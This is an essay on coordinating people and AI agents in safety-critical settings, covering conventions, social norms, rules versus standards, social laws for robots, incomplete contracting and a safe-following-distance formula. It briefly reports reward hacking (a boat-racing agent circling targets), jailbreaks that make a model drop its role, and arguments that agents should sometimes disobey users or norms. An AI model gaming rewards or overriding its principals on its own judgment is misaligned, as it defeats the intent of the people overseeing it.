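# Coordinating humans and AI agents in safety-critical settings: explicit rules, shared norms and the evidence for each

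## What coordination, rules and norms mean where errors are costly

Coordination between people and AI systems means that each side fits its actions to what the other is about to do, without either controlling the other. This has become a practical subject because driverless cars, trading programs and diagnostic software operate among people who have to anticipate them, and a wrong guess can kill someone or lose a great deal of money. For example, a driverless car and a pedestrian might reach an unsignalled crossing at the same moment. If the pedestrian expects the car to stop, and the car's software predicts that the pedestrian will walk, the pedestrian crosses safely. It is just as safe for the car to go first if the pedestrian expects it to and the software predicts that the pedestrian will wait. If the expectations don't match, the two can collide.

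| | Pedestrian walks | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car drives on** | Collision | Safe, car first |
| **Car stops** | Safe, pedestrian first | Both lose time |

### Coordination problems and conventions

A situation like this is a coordination problem because each party's best action depends on what the other does, and more than one matching pair of actions would work. *Convention* (1969), by the philosopher David Lewis, defines the term more tightly. The parties' interests must largely coincide, and there must be at least two outcomes that he calls proper coordination equilibria. In such an outcome, each party would do worse by acting differently alone, and nobody would gain if any other single party acted differently. Suppose the car stops and the pedestrian walks. If the car had driven on, the two would have collided, and if the pedestrian had waited, neither would have moved.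 The outcome in which the car drives on and the pedestrian waits passes the same test, so something has to select between the two.

Some conflict can remain, since the pedestrian and the car's passenger would each rather go first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates this with a dropped telephone call. The person who waits gets a payoff of 2, the person who rings back and pays for the call gets 1, and both get nothing if both dial or both wait. The crossing has the same structure, but with a far heavier penalty if both go.

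Lewis's answer to the selection problem is that people succeed through matching expectations, whatever the source of those expectations. They can agree in advance. If they cannot talk, they can pick whichever option stands out, and the economist Thomas Schelling found that experimental subjects often did this much better than chance. In familiar situations they follow precedent. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off every local call after three minutes. Residents soon developed a practice where the original caller rang back while the other person waited. They could instead have had the older person ring back, or the person who had received the call. Newcomers heard about the practice or learned it from experience, and it lasted about a decade, until the cutoffs ended.

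That is a convention, a regular way of solving a coordination problem that each party follows because it expects the others to. Lewis's full definition adds two conditions that matter for machines. The first is that some other regularity could have done the same job, so a newcomer cannot deduce the convention and has to find out which one is in force. The second is that the arrangement is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Tyler Burge doubts that the participants need to know of any alternative, and Ken Binmore rejects the requirement of common knowledge. Still, establishing common knowledge is a real difficulty at the crossing, because a car that will certainly stop is of little use to a pedestrian who does not know that it will.

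Lewis also remarks that a child who conforms to a convention of language without any reason is not a party to it. A car that stops because a programmer wrote a stopping rule is in much the same position. The pedestrian can rely on the car to stop, but people sustain a convention by adjusting to each other, and here only the pedestrian adjusts.

### Social norms

Conventions work because nobody wants to deviate. They do not explain why a driver in a hurry gives way to a pedestrian who would certainly jump back, when pushing on would save the driver a few seconds. Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, explains such cases by social norms. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*, she counts a behavioural rule as a social norm in a population when enough people know that the rule exists and applies, and prefer to follow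 it provided they hold two beliefs. One is the empirical expectation that enough other people follow the rule. The other is the normative expectation that enough other people expect me to follow it, and may punish or reward me accordingly. The driver gives way because he believes that other drivers do and that people think he ought to, and if he lost either belief he would drive on.

On Bicchieri's account, a norm changes the game people are playing. Her example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the players hold a norm of cooperation and both expectations are in place, mutual cooperation becomes the best outcome for them, and the dilemma becomes a coordination problem. The dilemma can return, and Bicchieri notes that in repeated laboratory games of this type, cooperation starts high and then falls steeply once some players defect.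 Norms of this kind look more fragile than conventions, because even a selfish person has a reason to follow a convention. A fleet of driverless cars that pushed in wherever it safely could might weaken human drivers' habit of giving way, although this is an inference from the theory, not an observation.

Conventions and norms also overlap. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people who expect and prefer that someone conform will reproach or distrust that person for not doing so. Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, and that rational agents could keep up a convention indefinitely without regarding it as a norm or enforcing it. The agents she imagined are much like driverless cars that all run the same software.

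### Where explicit rules and shared norms overlap

An explicit rule is an instruction stated in words or code before the situation it governs arises. A shared norm is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to hold them to it. The contrast is sharpest between legal and social norms, as Bicchieri (2014) describes them in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*. A legal norm comes from the state and specifies whom it binds, under what conditions, and with what penalty. A social norm is often unspoken and much less specific, and people can seldom tell when or how it began. Bicchieri uses "social norm" only for informal norms, but a shared norm, as defined here, may be written.

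Few cases are so pure. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, by Kelly, Westra and Setman, gives the side of the road on which people drive as an example of a norm that also appears in formal law. Lewis thought driving on the right was no less a convention because the highway patrol enforced it, since a driver who expected everyone else to drive on the left would do so too, regardless of the police. A law can also exist without a matching norm. Bicchieri describes a society whose laws forbid bribing officials, and many of whose members personally condemn corruption, but in which bribery is widespread and tolerated. A machine programmed only with that society's laws would mispredict much of what people there do.

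In *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) review research on how drivers negotiate with one another and argue that law alone is a poor guide to behaviour on the road. Traffic law has gaps. A driver changing lanes in dense traffic must not hit anyone, but no statute describes how to compete or cooperate for a space. Drivers also break the law in small ways to keep traffic moving. In one of the review's examples, a driver crosses a solid white line to pass on the right of a car waiting to turn left. A driverless car that follows the law rigidly can therefore confuse people, for example by sitting at a stop sign for a full three seconds. Wang and colleagues want driverless cars to understand the norms that drivers follow, not to break the law. But where drivers expect a small infringement, the manufacturer must either program the car to commit it or accept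 that the car will sometimes surprise people.

Some norms can't be written down as rules. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) separates explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which nobody can put into a single standard form even though people agree on what counts as a breach. The paper's example is how close to stand to someone in conversation. Another could well be how fast a car can roll towards a crossing before a pedestrian stops trusting it.

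Explicit arrangements can also coordinate people in ways that private judgement cannot. Say two friends want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets 2 points for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's, and nothing if they miss each other. The Stanford entry on convention shows that if each picks at random, using odds that neither would gain by changing, they often end up in different places and each averages only 2/3. If they decide by tossing one coin that both can see, each averages 3/2. A traffic light serves the same purpose as the coin. Wang and colleagues do not count two drivers at a signalled junction as interacting, because the light already determines who goes first.

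### How an AI system comes to have a norm

A specified norm is one that designers or an authority write into a system or its operating procedure, such as a speed limit in a car's software. Other people can read it and test the system against it, but it covers only what its writers foresaw and managed to state. Leibo and colleagues recall a problem that AI safety researchers posed in 2016: a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but set stray telephones aside. At the time, researchers assumed that the designer would have to write such common-sense limits into the robot's reward function, the formula for what it tries to maximise, and they expected this to be hard.

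A system can instead learn a norm from human behaviour. Leibo and colleagues argue that language models have largely removed the difficulty with the robot. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing already encodes that a telephone is more likely than a wrapper to belong to someone, and its operator can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. The argument is persuasive, but it establishes only the first of Bicchieri's conditions, that the system knows the rule exists and where it applies. It does not show that the system will act on the rule, and Leibo and colleagues themselves mention jailbreaks, in which a model drops the role its operator gave it.

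Lewis's analysis of precedent exposes a further weakness in learning from examples. Suppose Ann rings Ben, the line drops, and Ann rings back. The next day Ben rings Ann and the line drops again. Ann should dial if the precedent was "Ann rings back", but Ben should if it was "the original caller rings back". Every set of past cases fits countless regularities, and people manage only because they mostly notice the same ones. A machine that learned from the same cases may have learned a different regularity, and nobody would find out until the two regularities required different actions.

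The remaining kind of norm emerges from repeated dealings between the parties, without anyone laying it down in advance. Lewis borrows David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common rhythm that neither could easily describe. AI agents that adapt to their partners, whether people or other AI agents, can form such norms too. The result is not guaranteed to be good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, many norms that persist are inefficient and even widely unpopular. A single system may well have norms of all three kinds, such as a coded speed limit, a learned estimate of when pedestrians will step out, and a habit formed with the staff who work beside it.

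### What high stakes change

A safety-critical setting is an activity in which an error can cause death, injury or large and hard-to-reverse loss. Two of Lewis's games show why coordination is harder there. In the simplest, the players earn 1 if they match and 0 if they do not, so a player should act on any expectation that is more likely than not to be right. In the other, a player earns 3 if both choose the first option and 1 if both choose the second, but loses 26 by choosing the first option alone and gets 0 by choosing the second alone. If *p* is the probability that the other player chooses the first option, choosing it is worth 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*), against 1 − *p* for the second, so the first is better only if *p* is above 0.9. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 26, the threshold rises to about 0.997. A party that cannot be that confident does best to hold back, but on the road this can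 also be dangerous. Wang and colleagues warn that a car that hesitates between yielding and passing can itself cause jams and accidents.

High stakes also rule out trial and error, the usual way of learning unwritten norms. Bicchieri observes that people learn many social prohibitions, such as not staring at passers-by, only in this way. A visitor to a foreign country may be embarrassed by such errors, but a car that learned the local way of crossing by trial and error would cause casualties. Its developers therefore have to find the errors in simulation, in recorded traffic or under close supervision.

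Rare cases matter most, because precedent is strongest in situations that are frequent and alike, which everyone has already practiced. In an unfamiliar situation, two people fall back on whichever option stands out to both of them, but the same option may not stand out to both a person and a machine.

Someone must also answer for the result. Bicchieri remarks that it makes no sense to resent a computer for malfunctioning, although it is reasonable to resent a seller who should have known about the defect. Investigators can question the person who wrote a specified norm, but it is harder to trace a learned or emergent norm to someone responsible. The injured party has an equally strong claim to an answer in both cases.

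In transport, driverless cars share streets with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, while remote staff respond to queries from the cars. In finance, automated traders buy and sell in the same markets as people, often faster than anyone can follow. In medicine, AI systems read scans or flag patients at risk, and a doctor decides whether to accept the output.

How much must designers and authorities write down before people and AI systems interact, and how much can they leave to expectations that both sides already share or will develop? The kinds of evidence on this question differ greatly in what they can show. Theory can show which arrangements would be stable if its assumptions were true. Formal verification can prove that a program obeys a stated rule, but not that the rule is right. In simulations and laboratory experiments, researchers can watch norms form and fail without hurting anyone.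 Clinical trials measure outcomes in real patients, and the operating records of driverless cars and financial markets cover ordinary use on a large scale. Accident investigators work one case at a time, reconstructing what each party expected just before those expectations failed to match.

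## What theory says about when to write rules and when to rely on norms

### The crossing as a game

Game theory can quantify what a driverless car and a pedestrian lose when they meet at a crossing and have no convention about who goes first. The payoffs in the table are invented for illustration. The first number in each cell is the car's payoff, which represents its passengers' interests, and the second is the pedestrian's.

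| | Pedestrian walks | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car drives on** | −100, −150 | 100, 50 |
| **Car stops** | 50, 100 | 40, 40 |

These payoffs again give two stable outcomes, car first and pedestrian first, and no convention selects one. In the mixed equilibrium, which treats the two parties as strangers, each goes with a certain probability and neither can do better by changing its own. Let *p* be the probability that the car drives on. Walking is worth −150*p* + 100(1 − *p*) to the pedestrian, and waiting is worth 50*p* + 40(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 3/13, or about 0.23. The same calculation for the car gives a probability of 2/7, or about 0.29, that the pedestrian walks.

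In this equilibrium, the car and the pedestrian collide in about 6.6% of meetings (0.23 × 0.29) and both wait in about 55%. The car can expect about 43 points and the pedestrian about 42. Both would do better under any convention about who goes first, even if one of them always had to wait. If the car always goes first, it gets 100 and the pedestrian gets 50. If the pedestrian always goes first, the payoffs are reversed. With a traffic signal that gives each of them priority half the time, both average 75. The convention doesn't have to be a written rule, since a shared custom gives the same payoffs.

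Raising the stakes makes the strangers more careful but doesn't solve their problem. If both losses from a collision are ten times as large, the car drives on in only about 4% of meetings and the pedestrian walks in about 5%. They still collide about once in 500 meetings, which is far too often for a busy road, and in 91% of meetings both wait.

With the payoffs in the table, the pedestrian should walk only if she is more than 77% sure that the car will stop, while the car should drive on if there is more than a 71% chance that she will wait. The car-first convention is therefore slightly easier to start, because the pedestrian has more to lose, and a law that gives pedestrians priority has to overcome that advantage. But once people are used to either convention, they have good reason to keep to it. Which convention will hold therefore depends on history as well as payoffs, and theory alone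 can't settle it. Answering that question takes evidence, such as a laboratory experiment on crossing with human subjects and simulations in which artificial agents form their own conventions.

### When a written rule pays for itself

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) treats the choice of legal form largely as a question of when to do the work of deciding what the law requires. A legislature that adopts a rule, such as "stop for anyone standing at the kerb", does that work in advance. If it adopts a standard, an open-ended requirement such as "drive with reasonable care", courts decide what the law requires after somebody has acted. Rules typically take more effort to create than standards but less to use, because under a standard drivers have to work out what reasonable care demands, and a court has to work it out again if there is a dispute.

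The more often a situation arises, the stronger the case for a rule over a standard. Suppose a rule costs $1,000 more to draft than a standard and saves drivers and courts $4 each time the situation arises. The savings cover the extra drafting cost after 250 cases, which a busy crossing reaches in a day. Driverless cars may meet a funeral procession at a broken traffic light fewer than 250 times in the lifetime of the rule, in which case a standard would be cheaper.

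Kaplow's analysis also covers rules that forbid harmless conduct or fail to forbid harmful conduct, and such errors can change this result. Suppose the rule gives the wrong answer in one case in 100, and each error costs 300 units more than a standard would have. The average saving per case then falls from 4 units to 1, so the rule needs 1,000 cases to break even. With one error in 50 cases, it never breaks even. Where an error can kill someone, the harm from the cases the rule gets wrong may easily matter more than the cost of drafting.

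One response is to write more detailed rules. In a later restatement, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A single speed limit and a forty-page table of limits for every kind of weather and road surface are both rules, because a driver can look up either before setting out. More detail reduces wrong answers but takes more work to write and apply. A person might give up on the forty pages, but a car's software could apply them in full, which suggests that rules for machines can be more detailed than rules for people.

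Kaplow also argues that if people can find out cheaply what a rule requires of them, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose content is decided later. His point concerns people learning their own duties, but in a coordination problem a rule also helps because everyone else can look it up. A pedestrian who knows that cars must stop for anyone at the kerb does not have to guess what a car's developers consider reasonable. The framework assumes that people respond to costs roughly as economists expect. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) revisits the comparison between rules and standards using behavioural research.

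A standard such as "drive with reasonable care" works differently when the driver is a machine. A car cannot follow it until developers have turned the phrase into distances, speeds and probabilities, or have trained a model that does so implicitly. This work moves from the legislature to the manufacturer, but it still happens before the car acts. The manufacturer can do it once for a whole fleet, so it adds little work per journey. But the result is a private rule that pedestrians cannot look up, so the public loses much of the predictability that makes rules useful for coordination. This argument extends Kaplow's framework, which he built for human conduct.

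### How hard it is to design the rules

Kaplow's comparison requires knowing how much it costs to draft a rule, but not why drafting is difficult. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) examines that difficulty in a building full of mobile robots programmed by different people. A single programmer could control them all, but would have to foresee every way they might interfere with each other and revise the program whenever a robot joined or left. Alternatively, the robots could deal with each conflict as it came up, by negotiating or by asking a central controller, but they might then have to negotiate at every step or overwhelm the controller with requests.

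Shoham and Tennenholtz propose a compromise they call a social law, a constraint that every programmer obeys and can assume the others obey. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two robots meet head-on, and nobody has to negotiate. The law limits each programmer's freedom but lets them predict something about the other robots.

Their case study is a square grid on which robots move from cell to cell and must never occupy the same one. If the robots cannot sense each other, a safe law is to have them all move in step, without stopping, around a single loop that passes through every cell. On a 100 by 100 grid, the loop is 10,000 cells long, so a robot that needs to reach the cell just behind it must travel 9,999 steps.

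A better law is possible if each robot can detect others one cell away. Shoham and Tennenholtz lay a coarser grid of main roads over the original one, with one-way traffic in alternating directions. At a junction, the robot that arrives first goes first, and a tie goes to the robot travelling along a column. Other rules restrict movement inside the blocks between the main roads. As long as the robots are few compared with the size of the grid, this law prevents collisions and allows routes close to the best available. Shoham and Tennenholtz report that naive laws based on everyday road customs, such as always giving way to the right, quickly led to deadlock.

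Designers had to dictate every move of robots that could not perceive each other, but a much looser law was enough once the robots had a little perception. By the same reasoning, a car that can reliably tell whether a pedestrian is about to step out needs fewer fixed rules than one that cannot.

A useful law has to forbid enough to keep the robots out of each other's way, and still leave each of them able to reach any goal it might receive. A ban on all movement, for example, would prevent every collision but also keep the robots from reaching their goals. If a law could permit or forbid 50 different combinations of situation and action, there are 2<sup>50</sup> possible laws, or about a million billion. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general. This means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one in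 a reasonable time for every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. Shoham and Tennenholtz also identify conditions under which the problem can be solved efficiently. The result is about the worst cases, so engineers may still find a good law by hand for a particular setting, as the two researchers did for the grid.

*Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) proposes that designers choosing among several workable laws favour those that restrict agents as little as possible (minimality) and are easy to follow (simplicity). But neither criterion would help at the crossing, where "car first" and "pedestrian first" are equally short and equally restrictive.

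A more serious gap is that the theory assumes agents will obey the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that if each agent has a different designer, some laws might be irrational to follow. This objection doesn't apply to conventions, since no agent gains by breaking one alone, but it does apply to a speed limit. A company whose cars go slightly faster than everyone else's may well gain from it, and then the law needs something else to support it.

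### Contracts that nobody can complete

Unlike the robots' grid, a street or a hospital ward has no fixed list of situations. Economists have long studied a similar difficulty in contracts, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the economists' results to AI systems. An ideal contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation, but real contracts never do. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it has no term for a hurricane that destroys the crop.

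Such gaps arise for many reasons. The parties cannot foresee everything, and thinking through remote possibilities takes more effort than it is worth. Some facts cannot go into a contract because a court could not verify them. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more or to let a court fill it in. Leaving a gap for a court to fill resembles using one of Kaplow's standards.

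Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find close parallels in the design of reward functions. When OpenAI rewarded an AI system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game, the system scored highly by circling a group of targets and never finished the race. A better-written reward function would have prevented that particular mistake, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield claim that mistakes of this kind are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should therefore plan for gaps instead of trying to eliminate them.

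Part of their argument implies that a more precise instruction can make behaviour worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for a measurable task can draw effort away from tasks that nobody can measure. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, it is fairly easy to reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. A designer who wants courteous driving may have to weaken the reward for speed, even though speed is what they can specify well.

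Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier AI safety research to show how people cope with incomplete instructions. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A human worker whose contract also covers only boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she would probably feel ashamed of causing it. Courts and customs have in effect added a term to her contract that requires her to avoid such damage.

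"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" conjectures that any robust solution to AI alignment will have to draw on norms from outside the system's own reward function. The paper considers giving the system a fixed list of values as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, how much a robot carrying boxes should care about breaking a vase in its path depends on the circumstances. The boxes might hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, so that nobody cares about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to those same patients.

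The argument predates modern language models, and one part of it is now dated. If Leibo and colleagues are right that such models already encode a good deal of common sense, a robot that runs on one would probably recognise that people value vases. But the worker goes around the vase partly because she would be held accountable for breaking it. The robot faces no such consequences, and these are harder to reproduce than common sense.

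Someone also has to decide what to do in situations the instructions don't cover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that, in the economics of contracts, control over an asset should go to the party whose decisions matter most where no contract can cover them. Applied loosely to driving, this suggests that authority should vary with the situation. Only the car can decide in the last second before a collision. If it has stopped safely in front of a blocked road, a remote human may well understand the scene better, and waiting for an answer does little harm.

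### Norms that form through use

People also fill gaps by adjusting to each other, without any court or contract. Grisold, Berente and Seidel (2025) base a theory of management on this process in *Guardrails for Human-AI Ecologies*. They use "ecology" to mean a setting in which people and AI agents coordinate partly by following social norms. Their theory combines research on social norms with predictive processing, a theory from cognitive science in which the mind constantly predicts what will happen and corrects its errors. They argue that agents follow and reinforce existing norms through their predictions about one another, and that new norms emerge in uncertain situations as agents revise those predictions after errors.

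The crossing game illustrates the mechanism. Suppose a pedestrian has seen nine out of ten approaching cars stop. She should walk, because 90% is above the 77% she needs. Then a new fleet arrives, and only six of the next ten cars stop. She has now seen 15 out of 20 stop, or 75%, so she should wait. If the cars' software also learns from experience, it will come to predict that pedestrians wait and will drive on more often. That confirms the pedestrian's new expectation, and the crossing changes from pedestrian-first to car-first without anyone deciding that it should.

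Grisold and colleagues advise managers and developers to specify norms for the situations they know and leave room for new ones to form elsewhere. They should encode norms so that they can evolve, monitor the outcomes and intervene when necessary. Emergent norms should be harmless and stay within guardrails that managers set based on the organisation's values. At the crossing, the operator could encode a rule that cars stop, monitor how often pedestrians with priority still hang back, and correct the fleet's behaviour before hanging back becomes the norm.

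This is more specific than a general call for balance because managers can look for repeated surprises, which mark where norms are missing or changing. But a prediction error shows only that someone's expectation was wrong, not whether the pedestrian should learn to wait or the car should learn to stop. The guardrails therefore have to come from values rather than predictions.

Predictability was already central to *Toward an Ontology of Regulation*, by Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues (2007), which examines how teams of people, software agents and robots could coordinate. They argue that the parties need both shared knowledge and a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken commitment to keep one another informed and to repair misunderstandings. When one party sends a signal, the other should acknowledge it, read it, say how it interprets it and indicate what it will do next. A car that flashes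 a light when its sensors detect a pedestrian has only acknowledged the pedestrian, who needs to know what the car will do next. This kind of exchange lets the parties discover a mismatch before they act on it, so it can replace some of the trial and error by which norms usually form.

The speed at which norms change also matters. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, warn that norms that change more slowly than the world around them come to seem irrelevant or lose people's trust, while norms that change too quickly leave people and organisations unable to coordinate. Baronchelli (2023), in *Shaping New Norms for AI*, adds that AI develops much faster than norms usually form, whether formal authorities set them, informal institutions shape them or they emerge from below. A company can change how its whole fleet of vehicles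 behaves with one overnight update, but pedestrians will need many encounters to adjust. Companies therefore have reason to announce such changes, and perhaps to make them more slowly than the technology allows.

### Preventing violations or punishing them

Whoever writes a rule must also choose whether to make it impossible to break or to penalize violations. A car's software could prevent the car from exceeding the speed limit, or it could allow speeding and leave the police to fine the owner. Researchers who study groups of artificial agents call a rule that can't be broken "regimented".

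The first safety argument for prevention is that punishment comes too late for the victim. Shoham and Tennenholtz can guarantee that their robots never collide only because every programmer obeys the law. Punishment is also a weak deterrent for software. Codreanu (2026) observes in *Cooperation After the Algorithm* that an AI system cannot incur liability or face a disciplinary hearing, so people and institutions bear the consequences of its errors. A fine might still influence the company behind the system, but it would have to be large. If inspectors detect one violation in 100, the fine must exceed 100 times the company's gain from each violation to deter the company.

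Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on constraints in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, a paper from AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents. They accept constraints for computational tools that have no agency, and they agree that designers can list constraints to fit every situation in a small, controlled environment. They consider this impossible elsewhere, so an agent will sometimes have to break a norm to act responsibly. In one of their examples, a user tells a robot guide dog to go forward because the pedestrian light is green, but the dog detects a car running the red light and moves the other way.

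Actions are easier to block in a digital environment than in a physical one, which tempts designers to replace norms with constraints whenever an activity moves online. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that this can infringe people's basic rights and make society less safe. It also removes a source of information, because deliberate disobedience can reveal that a norm no longer serves its purpose. They propose that institutions identify the type of disobedience before deciding how to respond.

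| Type of disobedience | Example from Slavkovik and colleagues | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | Punish |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Waive the penalty |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post images that a platform bans, to get the ban changed | Punish, and log as a sign that the rule may need reform |
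| Trolling | An owner has his car speed all the time to show that he can afford the fines | Punish, and ignore when reforming rules |

Ajmeri and colleagues likewise treat violations as evidence. They note that a single deviation may be noise, whereas a pattern suggests that the norm no longer matches people's values. They also propose that participants deliberately test norms through low-risk deviations that serve some value. This may be reasonable on a social media platform, but on a road it is hard to know in advance which deviations are low-risk, so the testing would have to happen in simulation.

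Slavkovik and colleagues proposed a conceptual design but did not test it, because they judged that they would learn little from a toy system in a narrow domain. The design's weak point is that much of the classification depends on the agent's explanation. A taxi could claim a medical emergency that never happened, and somebody would have to check. A defender of prevention could also argue that the guide dog does not need the freedom to disobey. Its designers could write the rule as "go forward on green unless a vehicle is approaching", which would turn the violation into a stated exception.

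Whether it is better to prevent rule violations or to permit them and punish the unjustified ones depends on how often exceptions are justified, how many of those exceptions designers can write down, and how well punishment deters. Suppose someone wants to break a rule on 100 occasions. On one of them, breaking it would avert a loss of 500 units. On each of the other 99, it would cause an expected harm of 10 units. Blocking every violation then leads to a loss of 500, while permitting them all leads to an expected loss of 990, so prevention is better. But if the threat of punishment deters four out of five of the unjustified violations, the expected loss from permitting violations falls to about 200, and prevention becomes the worse choice.

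There is a good case for leaving people able to break most rules, because punishment deters them to some degree and ordinary life includes emergencies that rule-makers did not foresee. Punishment does not deter software, and its designers can write exceptions into it. This favours preventing machines in safety-critical settings from breaking rules by default, with stated exceptions and a human who can authorise others when there is time. The argument weakens as machines enter environments where designers can foresee fewer of the exceptions.

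### AI systems that consult institutions

If designers cannot foresee the exceptions, they could instead build systems that find out what a community permits. Such systems would need what Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the work on incomplete contracts, calls normative competence, the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour provoked them and adjust later actions. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University develops the idea. The essay is mainly about protecting democracy, but its theory of norms, which Hadfield worked out with the political scientist Barry Weingast, is meant to apply to any group of agents.

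Hadfield and Weingast ask why people punish, and how they come to punish the same things, whereas most theories of norms try to explain why people comply. If a group reliably punishes a certain behaviour, self-interested members will avoid it. Punishment here includes mockery, criticism and refusal to cooperate, and it comes from bystanders as well as victims. Bystanders can act together only if they share a single classification of which behaviour is wrong. In a small group, this classification can remain implicit, as custom. As groups grow and become more varied, ambiguities and disagreements multiply, and people need an identifiable body such as a court to settle them. Hadfield and Weingast argue that such a body can coordinate people only if its classifications have qualities such as stability, clarity and neutrality.

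On this basis, the essay criticizes current methods for aligning AI, in which developers collect people's preferences, or write principles for a model to follow, and then train the model on the result. These methods fix the content of norms at one moment, but communities keep changing it. Seat belts were once optional, for example, and people adjusted fairly quickly after the law changed. A system that could only apply the values it learned in training would lag behind such changes. Hadfield instead proposes that AI systems look to the relevant institutions and respond to their current classifications. The essay adds that this will require new institutions that can operate at the speed and scale of AI, and whose classifications AI systems can read.

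This would handle the vase problem better than a fixed list of values, because the same system could behave differently in a temple and in an emergency ward. But learning from sanctions has a serious weakness in safety-critical settings. A system can observe sanctions only after someone has done something wrong, and the worst errors are the rarest, so it would have very few examples to learn from. The worker in the example did not need to break a vase first, or see anyone else punished for breaking one. A safety-critical system would therefore have to rely more on what institutions state in advance, which brings back some of the work of writing rules.

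Time also limits whether an AI system can consult an institution before acting. A self-driving car cannot do so in the second before a collision, although it could download new classifications overnight. Diagnostic software has longer to check, since a doctor usually reviews its output before anyone acts on it.

Sanctions also show only what a group actually punishes. In the society Bicchieri describes, where the law forbids bribery but people tolerate it, a system that learned from sanctions alone would learn to treat bribes as acceptable. The essay relies on institutions to prevent this, and in a democracy the people can reshape institutions that go wrong. If that works, designers need to specify less, but only because someone else keeps the institutions sound.

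### What theory cannot settle

All these arguments depend on quantities that theory does not supply. Kaplow's framework favours a rule once a situation has arisen often enough, but applying it requires someone to count the cases and estimate how much harm errors cause. The choice between preventing and punishing violations depends on how often an exception is justified, which can be learned only from records of actual use. Ajmeri and colleagues write that researchers lack the theories and tools to predict the tipping points at which people suddenly abandon a norm.

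The agents in these theories may also not resemble the machines now in use. Hadfield and Weingast assume that agents pursue their own interests rationally and avoid what others punish, while Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that programs obey whatever law their programmers adopt. A system that has learned from examples may do neither reliably. It may follow a norm in familiar cases and drop it in unfamiliar ones, even if nobody's incentives have changed, and only observing such systems can show whether they do this.

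Part of the choice is a question of fairness, which evidence can't settle. In the crossing game, both conventions produce 150 points in total, so they are equally efficient, but they differ in whether the passenger or the pedestrian has to wait. The people who share the road, or their representatives, need to decide which is fairer. If they don't, who waits will depend on how the fleet's software is designed and how cautious pedestrians are.

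## Turning norms into rules a machine can follow and engineers can check

Most drivers keep a safe distance without stating it in metres, but a driverless car's software needs a number. Someone has to choose it based on how hard the car in front might brake and how quickly the car behind can react. Engineers have developed several ways to write such choices down so that a machine can apply a norm and people can check it for mistakes before anyone relies on it.

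### A formula for a safe distance

One of the best-known examples is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses RSS to express mathematically the duty of care, the tort-law requirement that people take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It starts from five common-sense rules. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or take a right of way that nobody has given them. They should be careful where they can't see far, and they must avoid an accident whenever they can do so without causing another.

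The rule about the car in front becomes a minimum gap. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes. The car behind takes a moment to respond and, at worst, is speeding up during that moment. It then brakes until both cars have stopped. To be sure that they don't touch, the gap *d* must be at least:

*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)² / 2*b*<sub>r</sub> − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / 2*b*<sub>f</sub>

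If this comes out negative, the minimum gap is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *v*<sub>r</sub>, *v*<sub>f</sub> | Speeds of the rear and front cars | 20 m/s each (72 km/h) |
| *ρ* | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Most the rear car will accelerate while responding | 2 m/s² |
| *b*<sub>r</sub> | Least the rear car will brake after that | 4 m/s² |
| *b*<sub>f</sub> | Most the front car will brake | 8 m/s² |

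With these values, the rear car travels 10.25 metres while it responds and speeds up to 21 m/s. It then needs another 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be about 40 metres. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap falls to 22 metres.

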